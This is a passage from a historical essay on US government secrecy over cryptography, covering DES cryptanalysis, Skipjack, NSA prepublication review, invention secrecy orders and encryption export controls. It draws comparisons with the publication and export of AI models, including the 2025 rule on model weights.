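In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published another attack, linear cryptanalysis, which looks for places where an S-box behaves almost like a linear function. In the fifth S-box of DES, the second input bit ought to equal the XOR of the four output bits for about half of the 64 possible inputs. It does so for only 12, so a guess that the two differ is right 81 per cent of the time. Matsui chained such guesses together through the rounds until they revealed bits of the key.

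His attack needs about 2<sup>43</sup> known plaintexts, a sixteenth of the number that differential cryptanalysis requires. Known plaintexts are also easier to get than chosen ones, because the attacker can use any messages whose encrypted forms are available. In 1994 a network of twelve workstations recovered a DES key this way in fifty days, but trying every key remained more practical for anyone who could not collect so much text.

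The IBM team required that no single output bit of an S-box be close to a linear function of the input. Coppersmith says a better rule would also have covered combinations of output bits, but as far as he remembers, the team had no such rule. Either the NSA did not know about linear cryptanalysis when it reviewed DES, or it knew and did not tell IBM. If IBM had published its criteria in 1977, an outside reader might have noticed the gap, and NBS could have corrected it before millions of people depended on the cipher.

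### Why the secret lasted, and what it cost

Few people outside government could have found differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s. Boak describes the NSA as having a near-monopoly on cryptography in the United States until about 1970, with little published work on how to break ciphers. Researchers also had not been told that a powerful general attack existed. They knew that IBM was withholding something, but many thought it was a trapdoor.

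Even the complete cipher gave little clue to the attack that explained its design. In 1976 Hellman, Diffie, Merkle and four colleagues worked out several of IBM's S-box criteria by studying the published tables, as Coppersmith acknowledges, but they did not discover the attack. By contrast, public-key methods followed within a year of the bare idea, partly because Diffie and Hellman had told everyone which problem to solve.

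The secret did not last long once more people were openly designing and attacking ciphers. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to break FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Biham and Shamir began their work that year and credit FEAL with prompting it. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on eight-round DES at a conference without revealing the method. In 1990 Sean Murphy published the technique in an attack on the original four-round FEAL that needed only 20 chosen plaintexts. Because several researchers converged on the idea in about two years, it would probably have come out soon even without Biham and Shamir.

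DES itself benefited from the arrangement. Its users got protection against an attack that the public had never heard of, and criminals did not learn the attack. But other designers could not copy a defence whose purpose they did not know:

- **FEAL-8.** NTT introduced this eight-round version after den Boer's attack and described it as better than DES in several ways. Biham and Shamir broke it with about 128 chosen plaintexts.
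- **GDES.** Its designer claimed that this variant of DES was faster and no less secure. Six encryptions were enough to break it, in less than 0.2 seconds.
- **Khafre.** Ralph Merkle designed it years after he had helped to recover the DES criteria. Its 16-round version took about 1,500 encryptions and an hour on a personal computer.

It is hard to say how much harm this did. There is no public evidence that anyone used differential cryptanalysis against these ciphers while it was secret. The NSA could have done so, and keeping quiet was partly meant to give it that option. Other governments may have found the attack too. Boak complained in 1981 that he had yet to see an unclassified Soviet document on cryptography, so outsiders could not tell what Soviet cryptanalysts knew. After 1990 designers could at least defend their ciphers against the attack. Landau writes that resistance to differential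 and linear cryptanalysis often determined the number of rounds in the ciphers that competed to replace DES.

The distrust lasted nearly as long as the secret, and in 1994 Coppersmith was still trying to dispel talk of a trapdoor. DES still became one of the most widely used ciphers in the world. Its short key, which critics had objected to in 1976, finally made it obsolete. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000.

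### Skipjack

The US government withheld the algorithm itself for its next cipher for public use. In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government held copies of the keys for police with legal authority to listen, an arrangement called key escrow. The NSA designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and classified it. People could buy a device and knew what it was for, but they could not examine how it worked, contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle.

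The main argument for keeping Skipjack secret was different this time. According to Landau, Kent and colleagues, supporters of Clipper wanted to offer people good security without releasing strong cryptography that would frustrate the police and intelligence agencies. If the government had published Skipjack, anyone could have built it into a product that had no escrow. The government therefore kept the algorithm inside tamper-resistant chips, but it let a few outside experts, including the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, review the system. Crypto Museum recounts that in 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T found a flaw that let users get round the escrow.

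The government disclosed the secret voluntarily. On 23 June 1998 the Department of Defense announced in *Encryption Formulas Declassified* (1998) that the NSA would release Skipjack. It was the first time the agency had declassified such an algorithm and made it commercially available. The department hoped companies would use it to build reasonably priced security products. A description of the algorithm appeared online the next day.

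Working as outsiders, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) posted their first results on 25 June in *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*, "after several hours of analysis". *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) lists their later work. By 2 July they could break a version of Skipjack that lacked only three of its 320 XOR operations, using 2<sup>9</sup> chosen plaintexts and about a million steps. They then found an attack on 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds that was faster than trying every key. It relied on "impossible differentials", differences that can never occur, so any guess at the key that produces one must be wrong.

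None of these attacks broke the full cipher, and Skipjack's 80-bit key made it far harder to search by brute force than DES. But the results showed that Skipjack had only a thin margin of safety, which its users could not have learned from outside researchers in the previous five years. Those five years are a poor guide to how long such a secret can last, because the government chose to declassify the algorithm. They do show that classification held back open analysis almost completely, since researchers made more progress in a week with the algorithm than in five years without it.

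## Prepublication review of cryptography papers

The US government could classify Skipjack because its own staff had designed it. It had much less power over ciphers that professors and companies invented. Around the time of the Meyer letter in 1977, the NSA began looking for ways to intervene before such work became public. It used secrecy orders on patent applications and tried to influence research grants, then settled on a voluntary review of papers before publication. Any author could ignore the review, and it changed few papers. It was still running in 1996.

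### Secrecy orders on two inventions

A patent gave an American inventor exclusive rights for 17 years in return for a full public description of the invention. That description can reveal far more than the product does. In 1950 a patent lawyer for the US Navy testified about a paint that let warships stay at sea for 18 months with almost no loss of speed. He said that nobody given a barrel of it could work out how to make it in any reasonable time, but that a patent application for it was "a book which tells the complete story". His testimony appears in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the result of a congressional inquiry into invention secrecy.

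The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep patent applications secret, even when a private inventor has had no government help. The Patent Office shows defence agencies any application that might harm national security if it became public. If an agency head decides that it would, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order and cannot challenge the decision. An inventor who then deliberately discloses the invention risks a $10,000 fine, two years in prison, or both. An order lasts for a year, but the agency can renew it.

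Inventors can appeal a secrecy order to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation, though few had done so by 1980. The Defense Department had received 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand orders that the armed services had requested. No court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified.

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on 21 April 1978 at the NSA's request. He had invented a cipher device to protect computers from intruders, and a foundation that handled the university's patents had applied to patent it the previous October. The order also bound the foundation and one of his graduate students. The Patent Office did not tell them why the device was dangerous, how long the order would last or how to appeal.

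Davida could not easily have obeyed the order. He first heard about it by telephone, while several students in his office listened. The departmental secretary might already have sent his technical report to anyone who asked for it, and he had used some of the material in a grant proposal. The order required him to name the people who had received the report, which would have involved his colleagues. He also worried that he might have to prove he had not leaked it.

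The university's chancellor protested, and the story spread from the *Milwaukee Sentinel* to the *New York Times* and then around the country. On 15 June, eight weeks after imposing the order, the Patent Office withdrew it in a single paragraph. Davida and a colleague received a patent for an enciphering circuit in May 1980, according to MDWiki's *George Davida*.

Three engineers in Seattle, Carl Nicolai, William Raike and David Miller, received an order at about the same time. They had designed a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios and planned to sell it. Nicolai publicly accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy, and the Patent Office lifted the order on 11 October 1978. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, later told the committee that his staff had disagreed about whether the scrambler was a threat. He also thought the dispute had been good for marketing, because customers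 would want a device the NSA had tried to restrict.

Inman described Davida's case as a well-meant attempt to hold a line that events had already passed. He pointed out that Davida would not have received an order if he had published in an academic journal. This was true, because the Act covers only patent applications, but it made the law toughest on inventors who brought their work to the government first. As the committee observed, inventors could publish without owning the idea, or apply for a patent and risk having the government confiscate it.

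### Who would pay for Leonard Adleman's research

Much university research on cryptography depended on grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds basic science. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, says that the NSA tried to stop these grants in 1975 by claiming that it alone could fund such work. The NSF's lawyers found no legal basis for this claim. From 1977 the NSF let the NSA comment on proposals, but it kept the final decision and refused to accept unexplained objections.

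In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ron Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA. He warned that open publication of the probable results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that both men talk to the NSA about funding. According to Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, the NSF told Adleman it would support his work on number theory and chip design but not on cryptography, and soon afterwards Inman telephoned him and offered to pay for the rest. The NSF usually stepped aside when another agency wanted to fund a project, but Adleman had to consider whether the NSA might classify work it paid for.

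The dispute reached the front page of the *New York Times* that August. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), the White House eventually decided that both agencies would fund cryptography. The NSF approved Adleman's proposal in December, with conditions that Wallerstein quotes at length:

- Adleman had to tell the NSF immediately about any result that might need classification.
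- He had to let the NSF review such a result before he published it, and wait up to 60 days for a decision.
- If the government classified the result, he had to help it secure all his notes and papers.

MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to the same terms. It already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment, and considered the new conditions unnecessary. Rivest received his grant in September 1981, after the two sides negotiated different wording. These grant conditions were stronger than the voluntary review scheme that followed, because researchers had to agree to the delay to receive the money.

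### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman first made the case for restricting publication in a 1979 speech, in which he also called for a dialogue with academics. He feared that foreign governments would improve their ciphers and that academics would find flaws in American ones, much the same fears Boak described to newcomers at the agency. The government was especially worried about its older equipment. According to Wallerstein, some machines still in use dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing others to last until 2030. A single paper could shorten the useful life of equipment that would take years to replace.

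At Inman's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included university administrators, the NSA's general counsel, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies. The NSF funded the group.

The NSA wanted compulsory review, and its proposals would have made it a crime to publish certain cryptographic research without a licence. Pierce notes that the proposals did not define exactly which information they covered, beyond requiring that its publication be "likely to have a discernible adverse impact on the national security".

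The group rejected compulsion. Its members had not sought security clearances, so they could not see the evidence for the NSA's fears, and they felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily if they had a choice. In January 1981 the group approved a two-year trial of a voluntary scheme:

1. The NSA would decide which areas of research it wanted to see, after consulting the relevant professional societies.
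2. It would invite authors in those areas to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal.
3. It would return each manuscript promptly, with any request to change, delete or delay something, and explain its reasons as far as it could.
4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five people with high-level security clearances. The NSA's director would appoint two of them, and the president's science adviser the other three.
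5. Authors and journals could refuse to take part, or take part and then ignore the NSA's requests.

Landau adds that the committee's decisions did not bind the NSA. They did not bind authors either, so an appeal could give both sides an informed opinion but not settle a dispute.

### Davida's dissent

Davida was the only member of the group to vote against the scheme. In his minority report, he gave several reasons for opposing restraints of any kind.

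He doubted that anyone could separate basic research in cryptography from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, so a reviewer who tried to suppress the applied knowledge would also suppress some basic research. He also expected that withholding results would damage the quality of research and change its direction.

Davida questioned whether the NSA had any legal authority to control publication. In 1978 the Justice Department had advised the White House that using the arms-export rules to restrain private cryptographic research was unconstitutional. Davida also feared that a voluntary scheme would be a step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary.

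Davida's broadest objection concerned the meaning of national security. Banks and businesses were sending more and more information electronically with little protection, and he thought this was a greater danger than anything foreign governments might learn from academic papers. Landau gives an example from 1972 and 1973, when the Soviet Union listened to telephone calls to and from the US Department of Agriculture and used what it learned to buy record amounts of American grain. Davida wanted the NSA to "perform its mission in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others".

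The majority answered some of these objections by making the scheme voluntary and temporary, providing an appeal, and accepting the need for restraint only as a working hypothesis. This did little to answer Davida's larger point about the value of strong civilian ciphers. Without access to classified evidence, the majority could not show that publication did more harm than good.

An advisory committee to the NSF took up that point in the same year. It called the scheme "unnecessary, unprecedented" and likely to harm American research. It saw no more danger in cryptography than in many other areas of basic research, and thought the field stood out because a single government agency had controlled it for nearly thirty years.

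In *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography*, a study for the Commerce Department, Walling, Parker and Wood (1981) argued that the government should weigh the civilian benefits of cryptography before restricting it. They recommended secrecy orders only where the government had shown that the danger outweighed those benefits. They also proposed helping inventors rewrite a patent application so that it no longer needed an order, which would have been a form of partial disclosure. Because their study was unclassified and dealt mainly with the effects on civilian life, they could not establish how often the benefits would outweigh the danger.

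### How many papers the NSA changed

The NSA objected to few of the papers it saw. Wallerstein reported in 1982 that about 46 had gone through the scheme. The NSA had security concerns about two, and resolved both with the authors. Landau counts 35 papers over roughly the same period, two of which had "minor changes". Only a few dozen people worked in the field, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year, so either figure is a substantial share of their work.

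Pierce nevertheless called the scheme a failure in 1984. Quoting the journalist James Bamford, he wrote that the researchers it was meant for had "all but officially ignored" it, and he added that many saw it as censorship. He also reported that the NSA had responded to the lack of cooperation by threatening to enforce stricter laws, as Davida had feared. Pierce wanted Congress to replace the arms-export rules with a limited review system that would satisfy the First Amendment.

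He compared the scheme with earlier attempts at voluntary censorship. A press scheme in the First World War largely failed because publications that had not joined printed what the others left out. But in the Second World War, newspapers generally complied with a narrow code that named the kinds of military information they should omit. Editors could easily see the reasons for these omissions, whereas the NSA could promise cryptographers an explanation only "to the extent feasible".

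Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* reports that researchers had submitted more than 500 papers to the scheme by January 1988, which is evidence against the earlier claim that they ignored it. The NSA would no longer give exact figures, but it said it had asked for changes in "a small number". At least one researcher did not publish because of an NSA request. In 1989 the agency said it approved about 93 per cent of submissions. At that rate, about 35 of the first 500 papers would not have been fully approved. The National Research Council found in 1996 that the scheme was still running and seemed to have had no lasting chilling effect.

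The NSA was dissatisfied for a different reason. Wallerstein writes that it worried about a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough, which an author might never submit for review or a journal might publish before the review was complete. Such a paper could do more damage than all the others together. A voluntary scheme could handle hundreds of ordinary papers smoothly and still miss that one, and the scheme had no influence over researchers in other countries.

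The scheme still gave the NSA a useful early look at the field. As Landau remarks, the agency could keep track of its competitors with little effort while they were sending in their own work. The NSA now seeks the first look at weaknesses that AI finds in encryption, which would likewise give it an early view of the field.

### The Fiat–Shamir secrecy order

The NSA's review did not stop other agencies from using the Invention Secrecy Act. In July 1986 Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, of the Weizmann Institute in Israel, applied for an American patent on a way to prove one's identity. Anyone who sees a password or card number can reuse it. Their method, a zero-knowledge proof, let a user show that she knew a secret without revealing anything about it.

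In a simplified version with small numbers, everyone uses the public number 77, which is 7 × 11. (In practice the number has about 150 digits, and nobody can find its factors.) Alice's secret is 2. She publishes 58, because 58 × 2<sup>2</sup> leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 77.

1. Alice picks a random number, 10, and sends Bob 10<sup>2</sup> mod 77 = 23.
2. Bob tosses a coin to choose one of two questions.
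3. If it is heads, Alice sends the random number, 10. Bob checks that 10<sup>2</sup> mod 77 = 23.
4. If it is tails, Alice sends her random number times her secret, 20. Bob checks that 58 × 20<sup>2</sup> mod 77 = 23.

An impostor can prepare a number that passes whichever check she expects, but she would need to know the secret to be sure of passing both, so Bob catches her half the time. After 20 rounds, her chance of deceiving him is about one in a million. Bob never learns the secret because Alice uses a new random number each round and never answers both questions about the same number.

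The Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on 6 January 1987, three days before its six-month deadline, at the request of the US Army. By then the inventors had lectured on the method in Israel, Europe and the United States, and presented it at two large conferences in California. The order required them to warn every American who had seen the work and report every foreigner who had. Shamir asked the organisers of a forthcoming conference in New York to destroy their copies of the paper.

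The organisers told colleagues, who telephoned the NSA. A *New York Times* reporter called the agency too. The government rescinded the order within two days of those calls, though Shamir received official notice only about six weeks later. Defense Department spokesmen said the Army would not have asked for the order if it had known that the inventors were foreign or that the work was already public. The application had gone to all the defence agencies because it contained the words "potential military applications". Shamir gave his talk in May and thanked "the NSA guys" for their help behind the scenes.

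The NSA had no comment, but Shamir and others believed that it had intervened. Landau suspects that the agency wanted to keep its comfortable relationship with academics, who were now voluntarily sending it their papers. Its cryptologists also knew that the work was public, which the Army's reviewers did not. The order could not have kept anything secret from other governments, and it mainly burdened those who had tried to comply.

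### Khufu and Khafre

The voluntary scheme faced a more difficult test in 1989. Ralph Merkle, by then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, had written a paper on two ciphers, Khufu and Khafre, that ran quickly on ordinary computers. DES was fast on special chips but slow in software, and Merkle estimated that a cipher designed for software could run five to ten times faster with the same security. Such a cipher would have given anyone with a computer strong encryption without the need to buy special hardware.

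Markoff (1989) reported in the *New York Times* article *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* that Xerox had shown a cryptography paper to the government while seeking an export licence for a program. Xerox executives said NSA officials had told the company they preferred that the paper not be published. An NSA spokeswoman said the agency had no record of reviewing it.

Merkle telephoned John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco, to say that Xerox would not let him submit the paper to a journal. Gilmore had a copy from one of the paper's reviewers and posted the full text online the same day, 13 July. It went to more than 8,000 sites around the world. In Gilmore (1989), *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, he argued that Xerox had circulated the paper for months without conditions and that no law allowed the government to suppress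 it. He also offered printed copies for $10, so that the paper would count as published and be exempt from export controls. Merkle wrote to the sites to say that he disagreed with what Gilmore had done. Nobody prosecuted or sued Gilmore.

Gilmore claimed that the NSA had threatened to stop buying from Xerox if the company published. Xerox's vice president for research denied this and called the matter a business decision. If Gilmore was right, the scheme was less voluntary for a company that sold to the NSA than for a professor. Either way, withholding the paper required the cooperation of everyone who already had a copy, and the attempt failed as soon as one of them disagreed.

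Publication also exposed the ciphers to attack. Merkle criticised the secrecy around DES's S-boxes and built his own from random numbers using a published rule, partly to avoid suspicion of a trapdoor. Biham and Shamir later broke 16-round Khafre with differential cryptanalysis. NSA reviewers who knew that method could probably have seen the flaw in 1989, but they could not have explained it to Merkle without revealing the method. If the paper had stayed inside Xerox, the company might have sold the cipher without learning of the flaw.

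### The Corson report and NSDD-189

By the early 1980s the government was also trying to restrict research in other fields, mainly to keep technology from the Soviet Union. Pierce notes that in August 1982 federal agencies threatened export penalties to force the withdrawal of more than 100 unclassified papers from an engineering conference in San Diego.

A National Academies panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, published its report on the problem that year. According to the National Research Council, the panel concluded that "security through secrecy" would discourage scientific activity and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm national security. The panel wanted most university research to remain open, but accepted that the government might use limited restrictions in a small grey area of sensitive but unclassified work.

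Wallerstein, who described the cryptography scheme for the same report, doubted that other fields could easily copy it. Cryptography had few researchers and few troublesome papers, and the NSA understood the subject well enough to judge them. In most other fields, officials would find it much harder to work out what effect a single paper might have. AI research today involves far more people than cryptography did then, and no government agency understands it as well as the NSA understood cryptography.

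President Reagan adopted a simpler rule in September 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It covers federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. If national security requires control of such research, the government is to classify it. Otherwise agencies should leave it unrestricted, unless a statute provides otherwise. The directive therefore left little room for the grey area that the Corson panel had accepted. It does not cover research that companies fund themselves, so it would not have protected Merkle's paper at Xerox, and it does not settle what a private AI laboratory should publish.

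NSDD-189 is probably still in force, since a directive of this kind stands until a president replaces or withdraws it. The Bush administration confirmed it in 2001 and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2010. In August 2026 the White House issued a science and technology strategy that seeks new ways to protect American research, according to *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (Graham, 2026). The directive's future is less certain because it relies on classification alone, and it is unclear how the new approaches will fit with that.

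## Export controls on encryption code and AI models

NSDD-189 left unclassified research unrestricted unless a statute provided otherwise. One such statute, the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, allowed the State Department to treat encryption as a weapon and require a licence to export it. For the most part, the law let people send ideas abroad but not working code, which imposed a kind of partial disclosure on everyone who wrote encryption software. The United States and China have since drawn up controls on AI models that exempt published models, whereas encryption programs remained controlled even after publication.

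### Encryption as a munition

The United States keeps two main lists of controlled exports. The State Department's Munitions List covers military equipment, and the Commerce Department's list covers "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Encryption appeared on both. The National Research Council found in 1996 that most products with keys longer than 40 bits were still on the Munitions List, along with tanks, body armour and radar. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the State Department routinely refused encryption exports, while the Commerce Department routinely approved them.

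A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a DES key has 65,536 times as many. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found a 40-bit key from Netscape's web browser in eight days, mostly using about 120 ordinary workstations. The NSA could presumably do it much faster.

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) also covered "technical data", meaning information needed to design, make, operate or repair a listed item. The rules excluded general scientific and mathematical principles that universities commonly teach, and anything already in the public domain. They therefore separated general theory from details in roughly the same way as partial disclosure.

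Disclosing technical data to a foreigner inside the United States counted as an export, even in conversation. The Commerce Department has a similar rule for dual-use technology and calls such a disclosure a "deemed export". According to the National Research Council, the government used the restriction on technical data against papers at open scientific meetings in the United States, because foreigners might be in the audience. Meyer had raised this danger before the Ithaca conference.

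A federal appeals court narrowed the definition of technical data in 1978 to avoid a conflict with the First Amendment, and the State Department adopted the narrower reading in 1984. Pierce still thought the rules were unconstitutional that year, partly because they did not guarantee that a judge would review the government's decision if it refused to let someone publish.

These limits did not help programmers much. The Munitions List named encryption software itself, so the government treated a program as a weapon rather than as information about one. It held that the public-domain exemption covered only technical data, so a program stayed under control even after its author had published it.

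### Karn's book and Karn's disk

Philip Karn, an American engineer, tested this rule in 1994. On 12 February he asked the State Department whether it controlled *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that explains how ciphers work and prints the source code (the form of a program that programmers write and read) for several of them. The department replied on 2 March that the book was outside its jurisdiction. A week later Karn asked about a disk containing the same source code, and the department ruled that it was a "defense article".

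Karn lost two appeals within the department and then sued. Judge Charles Richey ruled against him in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996):

- **Whether the disk belonged on the list.** Congress had barred the courts from reviewing this, so Richey dismissed the claim.
- **Free speech.** Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protected the code and the programmers' comments in it. He found that the government was controlling the disk because of what people could do with it and not because of any ideas it expressed. The rule therefore only had to serve an important interest without restricting speech more than necessary, and he held that it did.
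- **Treating the book and disk differently.** This was rational, because Karn conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort.

Karn argued that the rule was pointless, since foreigners could type in the code from the book or find the same ciphers on the internet. Richey would not examine this because he regarded it as a foreign policy judgement for the president. He added that without the rule, foreign intelligence targets would have more encryption products to choose from.

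The book and the disk contained the same source code. Both sides agreed that someone with the disk would still have to write extra instructions for input and output, then compile the program, before it could encrypt anything. By restricting the disk, the government withheld only the convenience of not having to type or scan the code. Karn appealed, but by then the Commerce Department was taking over the controls. In August 1997 the U.S. Department of Commerce (1997) classified the disk again and still required a licence to export it.

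### Exporting PGP on paper

Supporters of Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) showed that the distinction between paper and disk could delay people only slightly. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the program in 1991 so that ordinary people could encrypt their email. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet, and federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had exported a munition. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

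In 1997 Zimmermann's company printed the source code of PGP 5.0 as a set of books with more than 6,000 pages. It added check numbers to the printed lines so that readers could find scanning errors. The books left the United States legally. Ståle Schumacher, a Norwegian programmer, organised more than 70 volunteers across Europe, who spent over 1,000 hours scanning and correcting the pages until they had a working program.

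A thousand hours is about half a year's work for one person, so the controls did little to delay a motivated group copying a large program. A short program took almost no work to copy. In 1995 the British programmer Adam Back wrote RSA in three lines of Perl code, and opponents of the controls printed the code on T-shirts.

### Is source code speech?

Daniel Bernstein began a more successful challenge as a graduate student at Berkeley. He had written Snuffle, a short program that turns a hash function into a cipher. A hash function condenses a file into a short fingerprint, and the export rules exempted it because it does not conceal messages. Snuffle showed that anyone with an exempt hash function could make an export-controlled cipher with very little extra code.

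The State Department told Bernstein that Snuffle was a munition and at first also appeared to claim control of his academic paper about it. After he sued in 1995, it said the paper needed no licence, but it continued to control the code. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech. That December, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), she held that requiring a licence for it was an unlawful prior restraint. A prior restraint is an order or rule that blocks speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards, and American courts rarely allow one.

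President Clinton had moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's list a few weeks earlier. He ordered that encryption software be controlled because of its function, not its informational value, and kept the distinction between printed and electronic code. Bernstein amended his complaint, and in August 1997 Patel ruled against the new regulations too.

An appeals court agreed with her, two to one, in May 1999. The majority found that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The Commerce Department could refuse a licence on vague grounds, with no firm deadline or court review. The judges stressed that they were not treating all software as expression. The dissenting judge thought that encryption source code was mainly a tool for making a computer do something.

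The court then withdrew this decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the main question.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him in 1997 that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing such code, but would need a licence to send the code electronically. A trial judge upheld the rule in 1998, finding that encryption source code was too functional to count as protected expression. An appeals court reversed that ruling in April 2000, holding that the First Amendment protects source code. But it also said that national security might justify restrictions, and it sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new export rules.

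None of these cases reached the Supreme Court. They left open whether the government could justify a licensing system with clear deadlines and proper judicial review, and whether compiled programs count as speech. The second question matters for AI because people read source code to learn from it, but nobody reads billions of model weights for that purpose. A laboratory could probably use Bernstein's argument to defend publishing its training code, but it would have a harder case for publishing its weights.

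### The National Research Council and the end of most controls

Bobby Inman, the former NSA director, argued in 1982 that the government could not publicly explain why it needed to restrict particular information, because the reasons were often more sensitive than the information itself. Outsiders could hardly test that argument. In 1993, Congress asked for an independent study of cryptography policy. The study committee was better able to test Inman's argument because 13 of its 16 members, including a retired deputy director of the NSA, obtained security clearances and heard classified briefings. Martin Hellman was also on the committee.

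The committee's report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (Dam and Lin, 1996), concluded that people could debate the policy reasonably without classified information, and that wider use of cryptography would on balance do more good than harm. It recommended that the government progressively relax export controls, but not abolish them, and allow easy export of products as strong as DES. This answered Inman more strongly than the Public Cryptography Study Group could in 1981, whose members had not seen the secret evidence.

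The government relaxed the rules more slowly than the committee wanted. From the end of 1996, companies could export 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop systems that let the authorities recover keys. The government dropped that condition in 1998. In January 2000 it allowed companies to sell most consumer encryption abroad, with keys of any length, after a single technical review. It also let programmers post publicly available encryption source code online if they told the government where to find it. Restrictions remained on sales to some foreign governments and to countries under US embargo.

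### FREAK and Logjam

American companies had met the old limits by making weaker "export-grade" versions of their products. The protocol that secures web connections supported these versions so that an American website could communicate with a foreign browser. In export mode, a server could use an RSA key of at most 512 bits. Many servers still accepted export mode fifteen years after companies stopped needing it.

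In March 2015 researchers in France and at Microsoft announced an attack called FREAK, which worked like this:

1. A browser asks a website for a secure connection with strong encryption.
2. An attacker on the network changes the request so that it asks for export-grade RSA.
3. The server replies with a 512-bit key.
4. The browser should reject a key that it did not ask for, but a bug makes it accept.
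5. The attacker factors the 512-bit number, works out the private key and reads the connection.

Factoring one key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many servers used the same weak key repeatedly, so an attacker could factor it once and reuse the result. More than a third of websites with browser-trusted certificates were initially vulnerable, including the NSA's.

Two months later, another group announced the Logjam attack, which forced a connection to use Diffie–Hellman key exchange with a 512-bit prime. It exploited a flaw in the protocol rather than a browser bug. Breaking an exchange requires finding either party's secret exponent, but most of the work depends only on the prime, and many servers used the same few primes. The researchers spent about a week preparing for each prime and could then break a connection that used it in around a minute. About 8 per cent of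 the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

Browser makers fixed both flaws quickly. There is no good public evidence of how often anyone exploited them before 2015, so the harm is unclear. The government had intended export-grade encryption to weaken the protection of people abroad, but it also exposed American users because everyone used the same protocol.

### What the controls slowed

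Export controls did little to stop foreigners from developing strong cryptography, because the theory was already public and many countries had mathematicians and programmers who could turn it into products. A 1999 survey from George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, and at least 167 of the products used strong algorithms. The following year, the US government chose Rijndael, a cipher by two Belgians, to replace DES.

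The controls probably did more to slow the use of encryption by ordinary people. American companies made most of the world's popular software. A single version sold everywhere could only include encryption weak enough to export, and producing two versions cost more. A Swiss company could sell an excellent encryption program, but few people would look for it if their word processor, email and browser came without strong encryption. The size of this effect is hard to judge because other factors also limited use. Computers were slower, and Inman had seen little foreign demand for cryptography even when it was available.

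This delay may have been what the NSA wanted. In Karn's case its deputy director argued that the spread of encryption products would make it easier for foreign targets to hide their communications. His argument did not depend on foreign experts lacking the knowledge, because the messages of a target who used a weak product that came with the computer were as easy to read as those of a target with no alternative. Outsiders cannot tell how much intelligence the agency gained this way, or whether it was worth the weaker protection for everyone else.

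Export controls on encryption may help a government if most of its intelligence targets keep using weak encryption, even if a few experts have strong encryption. Controls on a dangerous AI design would have a different purpose. One capable group could do great harm with a dangerous AI system, so delaying that group would be much more valuable than delaying ordinary users.

### The American rule on model weights

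The Commerce Department tried to control AI models directly in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its rule was mainly about advanced chips, but Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) notes that it also required licences to export the weights of large models, with exceptions for close allies. The department added these weights to its control list under a new item, 4E091.

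The item covered the weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, unless the developer had published them for anyone to download. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would need to run continuously for nearly four months to reach that total. The rule also exempted closed models trained with less computing power than the largest open model. A single company could therefore end the controls on many of its rivals' models by publishing a larger one.

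This was the opposite of the old rule for encryption software, which stayed under export control after publication. The Commerce Department thought that the benefits of open models at the time outweighed their risks, and no open model had yet passed the threshold. It could also do little about weights that people around the world had already downloaded.

The rule gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. No similar American licensing requirement for weights seems to have replaced it by late 2026. The United States still restricts China's access to the chips needed for training. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says these restrictions have helped keep American companies in the lead.

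### Published information and fundamental research

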